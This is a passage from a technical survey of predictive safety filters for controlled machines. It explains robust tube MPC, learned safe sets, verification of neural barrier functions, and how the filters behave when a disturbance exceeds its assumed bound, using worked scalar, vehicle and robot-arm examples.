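The terminal set need only be invariant for the model without disturbance, under the tightened limits, because $S$ already accounts for the disturbance. Raković and Mayne also assume a terminal cost that decreases along the plan, but they need it only to show that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the set point. A filter needs no convergence proof, since the controller determines where the machine should go.

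Finally, the controller must measure the state exactly, because $x(k)$ appears in both the starting condition and the correction.

### Tubes that grow along the plan

A common alternative starts each plan at the measured state, where the deviation is zero. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes this method, constraint tightening MPC, and the constant tube as the two most widely used forms of tube MPC. The set of possible deviations after $i$ steps is

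$$F_i=W\oplus(A+BK)W\oplus\dots\oplus(A+BK)^{i-1}W,$$

where $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. These sets grow towards the smallest possible constant tube. In the scalar example with $K=-0.7$, the half-widths are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on towards 0.2. The state limits along the plan are therefore 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825, and the input limits are 0.3, 0.23, 0.195 and 0.178.

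At $x=0.5$, this filter allows the full action of 0.3 if its terminal set is $|x|\le 1$, tightened in the same way. The planned states are then 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on, each at its limit. The constant tube with the same gain allowed only 0.183.

Since the new plan starts at the measured state, the proof uses the growing-margin argument from the previous section. An error $w$ in the first step shifts the old plan by $(A+BK)^i w$ after $i$ further steps, and the difference between $F_{i+1}$ and $F_i$ is just enough to cover this shift.

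How far a tube grows depends on how quickly the feedback removes deviations. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator, Linear and Robust Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a growing tube for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, and the tube's size follows the recursion $\delta_{i+1}=0.815\,\delta_i+\delta_1$. At the end of the 20-step horizon, the tube is 5.3 times as large as after the first step and within 2% of the size it would eventually approach.

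### Choosing the feedback together with the plan

Leeman and colleagues point out that earlier predictive filters all fixed the tube controller in advance, which can make them needlessly conservative. Their filter computes a new controller together with the plan at every time step. This controller can vary from one planned step to the next and can use all deviations from the plan so far.

The difficulty is that optimising over gains directly gives products of unknowns. Suppose an error $w_0$ hits the scalar system and the next two gains are $k_1$ and $k_2$. The deviation that remains after both corrections is $(1.2+k_1)(1.2+k_2)w_0$. System level synthesis avoids the product by optimising over the responses to each error. If the two corrections are $\varphi_1 w_0$ and $\varphi_2 w_0$, the remaining deviation is

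$$(1.44+1.2\varphi_1+\varphi_2)\,w_0,$$

which is linear in the unknowns. For a linear system, every linear feedback on present and past deviations corresponds to one such set of responses, and the optimiser can recover the gains from them. The margins are sums of absolute values of the responses, so the whole problem is still a quadratic program, though a larger one.

This filter accepts more states and intervenes less, but its guarantee still requires a known linear model, bounded disturbances, a measured state and a plan that ends in a robustly invariant terminal set. Leeman and colleagues also give a version that optimises offline. It uses a safe set of simple shape and a feedback that returns the system to that set within the horizon, and it is more cautious than the version that optimises at every step.

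### Nonlinear models

With nonlinear dynamics, subtracting the plan from the true motion leaves a deviation whose growth depends on where the plan is. Designers therefore rely on the incremental stabilisability from the previous section, now with a disturbance term. The distance measure in that premise is called an incremental Lyapunov function, $V(x,z)$, and each step must reduce it by a fixed factor, apart from the effect of the disturbance. Johannes Köhler and co-workers developed much of the corresponding theory for predictive control. If $\rho<1$ is the factor and $\sigma(\bar w)$ bounds the effect of one error, the tube size follows

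$$\delta_{i+1}=\rho\,\delta_i+\sigma(\bar w),\qquad \delta_0=0 .$$

The linear example is the special case $V=|x-z|$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\sigma(\bar w)=0.1$. The filter only has to track one number for the tube, however many state variables the system has. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, note that designers can compute incremental Lyapunov functions by solving a finite optimisation problem, for example by imposing the conditions on a grid of states. This leaves the conditions unchecked between grid points unless the designer adds an argument that they hold there.

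*A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) uses no tracking controller. It assumes only that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant $L$, so a deviation grows by a factor of at most $L$ per step. After $i$ steps the deviation is at most $\bar w(1+L+\dots+L^{i-1})$, and the filter keeps a corresponding margin. This works well for short plans. In the scalar example $L=1.2$, and the margins are 0.1, 0.22, 0.364, 0.537, 0.744 and 0.993. By the seventh step the margin exceeds the state limit, so no plan can extend that far. With the feedback of −0.7, the margin never exceeds 0.2. The paper sets no explicit limit on the horizon but notes that longer horizons increase the margins and may violate one of its assumptions.

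### Neural network dynamics

Chen, Chee and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization*, combine several of these methods for a system of the form

$$x^+=Ax+Bu+f(x,u)+w,$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $w$ is a bounded disturbance that includes the network's learning error. The filter first simulates a reference trajectory and draws a box around each of its points. A verification tool then computes two linear functions that enclose the network's output everywhere in the box. The filter uses their average as a local linear model and treats the remaining gap as a further disturbance.

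Suppose that for $x$ between 0 and 0.5 the network's output lies between $0.10x-0.02$ and $0.14x+0.02$. The local model is then $0.12x$, with an error of at most $0.02x+0.02$. A smaller range of $x$ usually gives tighter bounds but leaves the plan less room to depart from the reference. System level synthesis then finds a plan and a feedback controller that withstand both disturbances.

The verification tool proves a bound on only one of the two disturbances, using the network's weights, so the designer doesn't have to assume that bound. The proof covers only the network, and a perfectly verified network can still be a poor model of the real machine. The bound on the difference between the network and the machine is therefore an assumption.

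Chen and colleagues also don't use an invariant terminal set, because one is hard to find for a neural network model. Their filter lets plans exceed the limits at a penalty, so the solver can still return a plan when no safe one exists. A plan that stays within the limits is certified over the planning horizon. At the next step there may be no certified plan, so the method doesn't guarantee safety for all time, even if the assumed learning error is correct.

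### When the state is uncertain

A camera or position sensor doesn't measure the full state, so an algorithm called an observer has to estimate the rest from the measurements and a model. Brunke and colleagues warn that a filter that ignores estimation errors can't in general guarantee safety.

Even a small estimation error, say at most 0.02, has a noticeable effect in the scalar example. Because the feedback acts on the estimate, the error adds at most $0.7\cdot 0.02=0.014$ to the disturbance at each step, and the tube's half-width grows from 0.2 to 0.228. The correction can then take up to $0.7\cdot(0.228+0.02)=0.174$ of the input, leaving 0.126 for the plan. If each new plan continues from the previous planned state, the plan can hold its position only up to $0.126/0.2=0.63$, compared with 0.8 without the error.

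For linear systems, Lorenzetti and Pavone (2019), in *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme*, use one constant tube, and the online problem is no more complex than for an exact model with a measured state. Brunke and colleagues treat nonlinear systems. Their filter carries a bound $\bar e_k$ on the estimation error, which follows a recursion like the one for the tube:

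$$\bar e_{k+1}=\rho_o\,\bar e_k+\sigma_o(\bar w),\qquad \rho_o<1 .$$

The filter adds this bound to the margins for future disturbances and can update it during operation, using the mismatch between predicted and actual measurements. The paper proves that the constraints hold despite the disturbances and tests the filter on a simulated mass-spring-damper system.

The proof requires the designer to bound the initial estimation error and the measurement noise, instead of assuming that the state is known. The measurements must also contain enough information about the state for the estimate to converge, which fails if an unstable variable does not affect them. The observer and the planner use the same model, so if the model-error bound $\bar w$ is too small, both the estimated state and the margins around the plan may be wrong.

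### Tubes learned from data

In all these methods, the designer assumes a disturbance set or bound and calculates the tube from it. In *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC*, Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020) instead train a neural network on recorded trajectories to predict the tube's width at the next step from its current width, the planned state and the planned action. The training loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates. For a 95% tube, it weights an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the best possible predictor underestimates the width in only 5% of cases.

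The model-error assumption is now that the recorded trajectories are independent samples from the same distribution as future ones, and that training finds the best predictor. Because the tube describes the machine together with its tracking controller, changing the controller requires new data. The planner can also change the distribution, because it favours plans with narrow predicted tubes and so may select cases where the network underestimates the width.

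Fan and colleagues widen the tube in unfamiliar situations, using a separate estimate of how far the input lies from the training data. They assume that this estimate is well calibrated, and they set its weight and an upper limit on the tube's width by hand. The terminal condition also relies on the network, because each plan must end at a resting point where the predicted tube no longer grows.

The theorem states that if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too (recursive feasibility), and that the constraints hold with probability $\alpha$ at each step (a stage-wise guarantee). The proof of recursive feasibility proves less than the theorem states, because it relies on the new tube fitting inside the old one, which holds only with probability $\alpha$ at each step. With $\alpha=0.95$ and independent steps, the chance that this holds for 100 steps in a row is about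 0.6%. The planner can keep the problem solvable by carrying over the old tube and ignoring the measurement, but the tube may then no longer contain the machine.

In simulations of a system with six state variables, Fan and colleagues compared learned 95% tubes with bounds they had calculated for worst-case noise at every step. The learned tubes were slightly narrower because the training data rarely contained worst-case noise sequences. A learned tube can still meet a 95% target for typical noise, but unlike the calculated bounds, it does not cover every noise sequence within the assumed limit.

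## The assumption that the safe set is invariant

A filter can have a correct error bound and still fail, because its proof also assumes that the designer knows a set in which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Designers usually calculate or learn this set from the same imperfect model, so a small model error can make the set wrong.

### Invariance and a weaker condition

A set $S$ inside $X$ is control invariant if every state in it has an allowed action that leads back into it:

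$$\forall x\in S\ \ \exists u\in U:\quad f(x,u)\in S.$$

It is robustly control invariant if this remains true under every error in the disturbance set:

$$\forall x\in S\ \ \exists u\in U\ \ \forall w\in W:\quad f(x,u)+w\in S.$$

The order of the quantifiers matters because the controller must choose an action before the error is known, so a single action has to work for every $w$.

The union of two invariant sets is invariant, but a subset of an invariant set need not be. In the scalar example with errors up to 0.1, the interval $|x|\le 1$ is robustly invariant. The interval $|x|\le 0.05$ is not, because the error alone can push the state out of it. A plan could still safely end in the smaller interval, since the system can stay within the larger one afterwards.

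A safe terminal set only has to be one from which the terminal controller satisfies the constraints forever, even if the state leaves the set. This condition is weaker than invariance, and it is enough for Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter, which uses a shrinking-horizon backup.

### A vehicle that brakes less well than its model

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle at distance $d$ and speed $v$, and the model assumes that it can brake at 5 m/s². Under this assumption it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so the modelled safe set is $d\ge v^2/10$. At 10 m/s, the modelled stopping distance is 10 m. If the brakes achieve only 4.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 11.1 m, and if it starts braking 10 m away, it hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s.

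Over a time step of 0.1 s, the model's error is only 0.05 m/s in speed and 2.5 mm in position. But after one step of full braking, the vehicle is 9.02 m from the obstacle and moving at 9.55 m/s. Stopping from that speed would take 9.12 m even with the braking that the model assumes, so the state has left the supposedly invariant set although the controller braked as hard as it could.

The function $d-v^2/10$ can serve in all three families of filter, so all three can make this mistake.

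- A predictive filter uses $d-v^2/10\ge 0$ as its terminal set and approves plans that end on the edge of it.
- A barrier filter uses $h=d-v^2/10$. On the edge, where $h=0$, some allowed action must give $\dot h\ge 0$. Full braking at 5 m/s² gives exactly $\dot h=0$, but braking at 4.5 m/s² gives $\dot h=-0.1v$, so no allowed action meets the condition.
- A reachability filter uses a value function, whose value for this vehicle is the distance left after stopping, again $d-v^2/10$. The safe set is the superlevel set where this value is at least zero. Some authors reverse the sign and use a sublevel set.

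Robust versions of these filters account for the error when computing the set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, for instance, assumes that the disturbance takes the worst value in a bounded set, as *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes. If the designer knows that the brakes achieve at least 4.5 m/s², the robustly invariant set is $d\ge v^2/9$. The extra distance is $v^2/90$, which is 1.1 m at 10 m/s and 10 m at 30 m/s. A fixed margin tuned at 10 m/s would therefore be too small at any higher speed.

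### Learned safe sets

Designers can sometimes construct an invariant set by hand. For their pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues designed a linear controller around the upright position and chose an ellipse of states where the controller stays within the torque limit. They then used nonlinear optimisation to verify that the ellipse is invariant under the full nonlinear equations. The ellipse covers only a small part of the permitted states, so a filter built on it intervenes more than necessary.

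Designers often train neural networks to get larger sets for more complex machines. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) uses a network $\phi$ that takes a robot arm's joint angles and direction of motion and predicts the highest speed from which the arm can still stop within its limits. This is the arm's equivalent of the braking curve. The learned set contains the states whose speed is at most $(1-\alpha)\phi$, where $\alpha$ is a safety margin for the network's errors.

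Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach trains a network to approximate the reachability value function. Training minimises the network's violation of the function's differential equation at sampled states. A small average violation doesn't bound the error on the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to act. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that this edge becomes harder to learn as systems grow more complex.

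The resulting errors can be large. On one benchmark in *Contract2Reach* (2026), standard DeepReach labelled nearly the entire state space safe. On a system with 40 state variables, an improved version had the best scores for overall volume but completely misplaced the edge of the safe set on some slices of the state space. These slices take up so little volume that they hardly affected the scores.

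A filter with a nearly correct safe set can still fail if its fallback controller is poor. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports a test in which only 0.7% of the states that DeepReach labelled safe were outside the reference safe set. DeepReach's own safety policy still led to collisions from 13% of the states labelled safe. A better controller could have avoided most of these collisions.

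### What an exhaustive check proves

A network trained as a barrier function is only a candidate until it is verified. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the two conditions a verifier must prove. Every state where the function is non-negative must satisfy the constraints, and each such state must have an allowed action that meets the barrier condition.

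Testing many states doesn't prove this. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give a counterexample with the system

$$\dot x_1=x_1+u,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_1+5x_2$$

and the candidate $h=1-|x_1|-|x_2|$, whose safe set is a diamond. The action can be arbitrarily large, and wherever $h$ has a gradient, some action meets the barrier condition. But the top corner of the diamond is at $(0,1)$. Just to the right of it, the condition requires $u\le -5$, and just to the left it requires $u\ge 5$. No action works at the corner itself. In fact, $x_2$ keeps growing from any state in the diamond with $x_2>0.2$, until the state leaves. Random samples would almost surely miss the points where $h$ has no gradient, so every sample could pass.

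Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem for ReLU networks, which are linear on each of many small regions. Their verifier checks every linear piece on the edge of the safe set and the points where pieces meet. The conditions are necessary and sufficient, so a violation is a real counterexample. Vertovec and colleagues allow other activations by dividing the state space into small cells and enclosing the network, its gradient and the dynamics between linear functions on each cell. The candidate is valid on any cell where these bounds satisfy the condition. Where they don't, the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier divides the cell further.

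Both methods assume that the equations of motion are known. If the model assumes a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², either method would correctly certify the set $d\ge v^2/10$, but the real vehicle would still crash. To cover model error, a verifier has to check the condition for the worst error in the disturbance set. If the deceleration could be anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s², the verifier would reject $d\ge v^2/10$ and accept $d\ge v^2/9$.

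### What a sampled check certifies

For systems that are too complex for an exhaustive check, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, certify a learned set statistically. They draw $N$ independent states from the set, simulate the learned safety policy from each and count the $k$ runs that violate a constraint. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set were unsafe, the number of failures $F$ among the samples would follow a binomial distribution. They pick a small $\beta$ and look for an $\epsilon$ that would make so few failures improbable:

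$$\Pr\big(F\le k\big)\le\beta,\qquad F\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\epsilon).$$

With confidence at least $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is then unsafe, because a higher failure rate would almost certainly have produced more failures.

Lin and Bansal tested their method on three simulated cars that must avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. They found 731 failures among 3,684,118 samples, which means, at 90% confidence, that at least 99.979% of the learned set is safe. Tolerating some failures is useful because a few bad states would otherwise force the designer to discard much of the set. Lowering the certified level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by about 45%. But a learned function can be too poor for any useful certificate. For a simulated rocket landing with no-go zones, no part of the original learned set reached 99.99%, so they first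 had to retrain the network on simulated outcomes.

The fraction $\epsilon$ depends on how the verifier samples states, and the filtered system doesn't visit states in the same proportions, so a small $\epsilon$ can be misleading. In the vehicle example, if the verifier samples speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 50 m uniformly, the real vehicle fails to stop from only 0.8% of the states in the set $d\ge v^2/10$. If it samples distances up to 500 m, the share drops to 0.07%, though the set hasn't changed. A controller that always drives as fast as the filter allows will reach the edge of the set at every obstacle, and the vehicle will hit each one.

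The simulations also rely on the model. If the simulated brakes decelerated at 5 m/s², the sampled check would find no failures. Lin and Bansal's certificate covers a finite time horizon, and they leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Predictive control without an invariant set

Another approach is to prove a theorem that tolerates errors in the set. In *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) train a network to imitate a barrier function that can otherwise be evaluated only by solving an optimisation problem. They prove that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set if the network's error is small enough. This conclusion is weaker because the neighbourhood can include states that violate the constraints.

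Receding-constraint MPC, which Lunardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the stronger conclusion under a weaker assumption about the set. The controller requires one planned state, not necessarily the last, to lie in the learned set $S$. At each new step, the position of that state moves one place closer to the present. A penalty encourages the last planned state to lie in $S$ too, and when it does, the required position moves back towards the end of the plan.

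According to the original theorem, this controller is recursively feasible if the system can return to $S$ within $N$ steps from every state in $S$, where $N$ is the horizon. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) corrects this mistake. The old proof relied on the planned state in $S$ staying the same from one step to the next, but replanning can change it. If different states need different numbers of steps to return, the number of steps left in the plan may never match the number needed.

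The corrected condition is that, for some $K\le N$, the system can return to $S$ in exactly $K$ steps from every state in $S$. An ordinary invariant set is the case $K=1$. When the required state is $K$ steps from the end of the plan, the system can return to $S$ at the end. With a large enough penalty, the solver will find such a plan, and the cycle repeats.

In *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025), the controller solves $N$ problems at each step, each requiring a different planned state to lie in $S$, and uses the plan whose safe state is furthest ahead. Because it tries every position, return times may differ between states, and the original condition is sufficient. The 2026 paper proves that an even weaker condition is enough, namely that for some $r<N$, every state that can reach $S$ in $r$ steps can also reach it in some larger number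 of steps, up to $N$.

If the designer accepts that the robot may abandon its task, $S$ needn't satisfy any return condition. It is enough that the robot can stop from every state in $S$ without violating a constraint, and that the computer can find the stopping trajectory in time. If no new plan exists, the robot follows the last valid plan to the plan's state in $S$ and then stops. This makes $S$ a safe terminal set as defined above.

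Lunardi and colleagues tested the 2023 method on a simulated arm with three joints, whose target was close to a joint limit. With a 2% safety margin on the learned set, the receding-constraint controller violated a constraint in 5 of 100 runs. Controllers that had the same option to stop but applied the learned set only at the end of the plan failed in 19 to 22 runs, and a controller without the set failed in 31. With a 10% margin, the receding-constraint controller still failed in 3 runs. In 500 runs with a similar arm, Fontanari and colleagues found that the parallel version completed up to 21% more tasks than the receding-constraint version and failed up to 6% fewer.

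These failures show that the theorems' premises don't hold exactly in practice. In the 2026 paper, Lunardi and colleagues used 100,000 states close to the edge to measure how often learned sets violate each condition. They counted a violation when the solver found no suitable trajectory.

| Condition on the learned set | Violations, four joints | Violations, five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Control invariant | 0.91% | 0.72% |
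| Return in the same number of steps from every state | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Return within the horizon | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Weakest condition for the parallel version | 0.02% | 0.071% |

The condition for the receding version is only slightly easier to satisfy than invariance. The weakest condition comes much closer to holding, but the theorem requires it to hold for every state.

A small set that is certainly invariant avoids these problems but worsens performance. In the 400 runs with four joints, a controller that required the arm to be at rest at the end of every plan never failed. However, its tracking cost was always more than 30% above the optimum, compared with about 15% to 18% for the controllers that used the learned set.

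All these theorems also assume an exact model. When Lunardi and colleagues randomly changed the masses and inertias of the simulated arm, larger changes caused more failures, and the team relied on hand-tuned margins to limit these failures. The receding version violated no constraints in a test on a real six-joint arm. But because of strong joint friction, the planner worked from its own previous prediction instead of the measured state, and the arm's built-in controller followed the planned motion. The planner therefore never had to respond to a prediction error, so the test is only weak evidence that the learned set would remain safe if it did.

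## What happens when a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound

A robust guarantee covers every sequence of errors in the disturbance set $W$, but no others. A learned model will sometimes err by more than the bound because the data missed a situation or the machine has worn. The outcome then ranges from no effect to a state from which no controller can return the system to safety.

### Where the proof breaks

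In the scalar example, the constant-tube filter for $\bar w=0.1$ uses the gain $-0.7$ and a tube of half-width 0.2. Only one line of its recursive feasibility proof involves the real machine. That line requires the real state, one step after the filter finds a plan, to lie within the tube around the plan's next state $z_1^*$. An error outside $W$ can violate this condition, and then the next plan can't start at $z_1^*$. The rest of the proof still holds because it concerns only planned states, so the old plan remains valid even though the machine may no longer be near it.

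The deviation from the plan goes from $e$ to $0.5e+w$, and its size must not exceed 0.2. An error of $w=0.15$ exceeds this limit only if $e$ was already above 0.1 in the same direction. Even then, the solver may find a different plan, because one exists for every state with $|x|\le 1$.

A persistent error is worse. Suppose the model has a constant bias of 0.15, the state is 0.9 and the filter applies the full correction of $-0.3$ at every step. The state goes to 0.93, 0.966 and 1.009. Each error exceeds the bound, but the filter can still find a plan after the first two steps. After the third it can't, and the machine has crossed its limit. The largest interval that is robustly invariant for an error of 0.15 has half-width 0.75, so the state was outside it from the start.

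### Harmless, recoverable and unrecoverable errors

A single large error can do harm when the predicted next state is close to the limit, even if the current state is not. At $x=0.5$, the growing-tube filter allows the full outward action of 0.3, which gives a predicted state of 0.9. An error of 0.15 then takes the machine to 1.05, past the limit of 1. With no action, the predicted state is 0.6, and the same error takes the machine only to 0.75.

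From 1.05, full correction moves the state to $0.96+w$, so the state shrinks only if the next error, $w$, is below 0.09. Any positive state $x$ outside the limit shrinks only if $w<0.3-0.2x$. The table shows what happens after a single push at $x=1$, where the model predicts 0.9 under full correction.

| Size of the push | State after it | Next error must stay below | Steps to return if no further errors occur |
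|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0 | never |

After a disturbance above the assumed bound pushes the state, errors within the bound are enough to prevent recovery. If the state is 1.05 and every later error is exactly 0.1, the state rises to 1.06, then 1.072, and keeps growing. A single error above the bound can therefore void the filter's guarantee, even if all later errors stay within the bound.

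Recovery is also useful only if the constraint can be violated briefly without serious harm. A motor that overheats for a second can cool down again, perhaps with some wear. But if the constraint is meant to prevent a collision with a wall, recovering after a violation does not undo the collision.

### Having no plan and violating a constraint

In the run from 0.9, the filter first failed to find a plan at the same step that the machine crossed its limit, because this filter accepts every permitted state. Usually the two events do not happen together. For example, the filter that kept a margin of $\epsilon=0.4$ had no four-step plan at $x=0.7$, although the machine could have stayed safe from there.

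The vehicle whose brakes were weaker than its model assumed is a more serious case. For about 1.4 seconds after leaving its modelled safe set, it violated no constraint, but no action could have prevented the crash. The infeasibility of the filter's problem does not distinguish between these two cases.

### What the filter can still do

If the solver finds no plan, it returns an error status and possibly the last point it tried, which may violate the limits or even the model's equations. The designer has to decide in advance what the machine should do in that case.

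For a nonlinear model, the solver may also fail to find a plan even when one exists. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, note that such problems are usually nonconvex, so the solver isn't guaranteed to find the optimum in the time available. Their controller therefore starts the solver from the old plan, shifted by one step and extended with the terminal controller, and uses that plan if the solver can't improve on it. This protects against solver failure as long as the shifted plan is still valid from the measured state.

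After an error outside the bound, following the old plan still helps if the tracking controller has enough input left. Suppose the state is 1, the planned state is 0.8 and an error of 0.15 moves the machine to 1.05, so the deviation is now 0.25. The planned action of $-0.16$ and the correction of $-0.175$ add up to $-0.335$, but the actuator can deliver only $-0.3$. With the full correction, the next deviation would have been 0.125 plus the new error. With the input limited to $-0.3$, it is 0.16 plus the new error, so the machine returns to the tube only if that error is at most 0.04.

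A backup controller's guarantee also holds only from a particular set of states and for errors within its own bound. If the machine is outside that set, braking or shutting down may still be the most sensible response, but the proof no longer applies.

### Soft constraints

Engineers commonly prevent infeasibility by softening the constraints. Each planned state may exceed its limit by an amount called the slack, which the optimisation objective penalises. Didier and Zeilinger observe that a filter softened this way generally loses its theoretical properties as soon as the system violates the constraints.

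In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger first describe a simple method for safety filters that uses two optimisations. The first finds the smallest total slack, or relaxation of the limits, that allows a plan from the current state. The second relaxes the limits by that slack and chooses the action closest to the proposed one. If a plan without violations exists, the slack is zero and the filter behaves as it would with the original limits.

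This problem always has a solution, but that doesn't guarantee that the machine returns to within its limits. Suppose the best plan satisfies the limits now and exceeds one of them three steps ahead. One step later, the shifted plan exceeds it two steps ahead by the same amount. The total slack hasn't fallen, so the usual argument doesn't prove progress, and new plans could in principle keep postponing the violation.

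A hard terminal set can also leave the controller without a plan, because the set may be unreachable from a distant state even if the state limits along the way are soft. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) shows this in a simulation of four connected water tanks, where the random disturbances grow from zero at step 50 to at most 0.05 at step 350. The controller with hard limits soon cannot find a plan. The one with soft state limits and a hard terminal set lasts longer but eventually cannot find one either.

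### Predictive control barrier functions

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve both problems by changing the optimisation that computes the slack. Let the safe states be those with $c(x)\le 0$, which in the scalar example means $c(x)=|x|-1$. The new problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{PB}}(x)=\min_{u_i,\,\xi_i\ge 0}\ & \alpha_f\,\xi_N+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\| \\
\text{subject to}\ & x_0=x,\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad u_i\in U,\\
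& c(x_i)\le-\Delta_i+\xi_i\quad(i=0,\dots,N-1),\\
& h_f(x_N)\le \xi_N .
\end{aligned}
$$

The $\xi_i$ are the slacks. The margins $\Delta_i$ start at zero and increase along the plan. The function $h_f$ is a control barrier function for the end of the plan, with the sign reversed from the earlier convention, so the terminal safe set is where $h_f\le 0$. At every state outside this set, up to some distance, some allowed action must reduce $h_f$.

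The increasing margins prevent postponement. When the old plan shifts by one step, a violation planned for step $i+1$ moves to step $i$, where the limit is looser by $\Delta_{i+1}-\Delta_i$, so the required slack falls. If the plan ended outside the terminal safe set, the extra step at the end reduces $h_f$ instead. The old final state then becomes an ordinary planned state and may need slack, so the weight $\alpha_f$ must be large enough for the reduction in $h_f$ to outweigh the added slack.

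The theorem assumes continuous dynamics and constraints, a compact set of inputs, and softened state limits that still define bounded sets. The terminal function must be continuous everywhere, and its safe set must satisfy the tightest state limits. Under these assumptions and with a large enough $\alpha_f$, $h_{\text{PB}}$ is a control barrier function. From any state where $h_{\text{PB}}$ is below a certain level, the filter brings the system towards the set where $h_{\text{PB}}=0$, provided no further disturbances occur. Every state in that set has a plan that satisfies the original constraints, so the filter's guarantee for the exact model holds again there.

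In the scalar example, one can use $h_f(x)=|x|-0.9$ for states up to 1.4, with four steps and margins of $0.01i$. At 1.4, full correction reduces the deviation by only 0.02, while the largest violation in this region is 0.4, so the proof requires $\alpha_f\ge 0.4/0.02=20$. No choice of $h_f$ can extend recovery to 1.5, because full correction there only holds the state in place.

This filter also leaves little room for new errors. At $x=1.05$, the only unavoidable slack is the current 0.05, so the filter accepts any action from $-0.3$ to $-0.27$. If the controller's proposal leads it to choose $-0.27$, the predicted state is 0.99. An error of 0.1 would then take the machine to 1.09, which is further out than the current 1.05.

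Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method in two simulations. The first used an unstable linear system with two state variables, each limited to between −1 and 1, and a horizon of 20 steps. The set with $h_{\text{PB}}=0$ covered almost all permitted states, and every run from the edge of the much larger recovery region returned to that set. The second used a nonlinear car model at about 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 m of the centre line and 45° of its direction. With a horizon of 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, all the runs shown from the extreme points of the recovery region also returned. Both tests examine only the return from a starting point outside the limits, so they give little evidence about what happens when the model stays wrong during the recovery.

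The terminal function can be a weak point for nonlinear systems. To verify it, the designer must solve optimisation problems globally. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest trying many random starting points in practice, but this could still miss a counterexample.

### When a larger error causes a proportionally larger violation

One would like a violation to be small if the excess error is small. Input-to-state stability expresses this for the distance $d(k)$ between the state and a target set:

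$$d(k)\le\beta\big(d(0),k\big)+\gamma\Big(\max_{j<k}\|w(j)\|\Big).$$

The first term depends on the initial distance and fades with time. The second grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is no disturbance. If $\gamma$ is linear, doubling the disturbance at most doubles the lasting distance. Didier and Zeilinger prove input-to-state stability for their approximate predictive control barrier function, with respect to disturbances and approximation errors. Their result also covers the original method.

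Such a bound holds for different disturbances in different theorems. *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (Didier, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to a safety filter that makes the system settle at a set point. The paper proves input-to-state stability only for disturbances in a set chosen in advance, so the result doesn't cover disturbances outside that set.

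Köhler and Zeilinger do cover disturbances of any size. Like the constant-tube method, their controller lets the plan start at a state $\bar x$ other than the measured state $x$. But instead of requiring $x-\bar x$ to lie in a fixed tube, it adds a penalty $\lambda V_\delta(x,\bar x)$ on the difference. A plan then always exists, because it can start from any state where the original problem is solvable. The total squared violation over $T$ steps satisfies

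$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\operatorname{dist}(x(k),X)^2\le c_1\operatorname{dist}(x(0),X_N)^2+\frac{c_2}{\lambda}+c_3\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\|w(k)\|^2,$$

where $X_N$ is the set of states from which the original problem has a solution. The constants don't depend on $\lambda$, so a very large penalty doesn't make the bound worse. Köhler and Zeilinger call the bound largely qualitative, because the constants are hard to determine accurately. It also counts all of the disturbance, including the part a robust design would have absorbed. They therefore describe a combined design that guarantees the constraints up to a chosen disturbance size and keeps feasibility and stability beyond it.

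The main condition is that the system is stable without control. The real machine and the plan receive the same input, so only the machine's own dynamics can reduce the difference between them. If the slope in the scalar example were 0.8, a deviation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.4, then 0.32, whatever the input, but with the actual slope of 1.2 it grows. For unstable systems, Köhler and Zeilinger's method requires a stabilising feedback and input limits that the controller may exceed, which is rarely possible if the limit is a motor's maximum torque.

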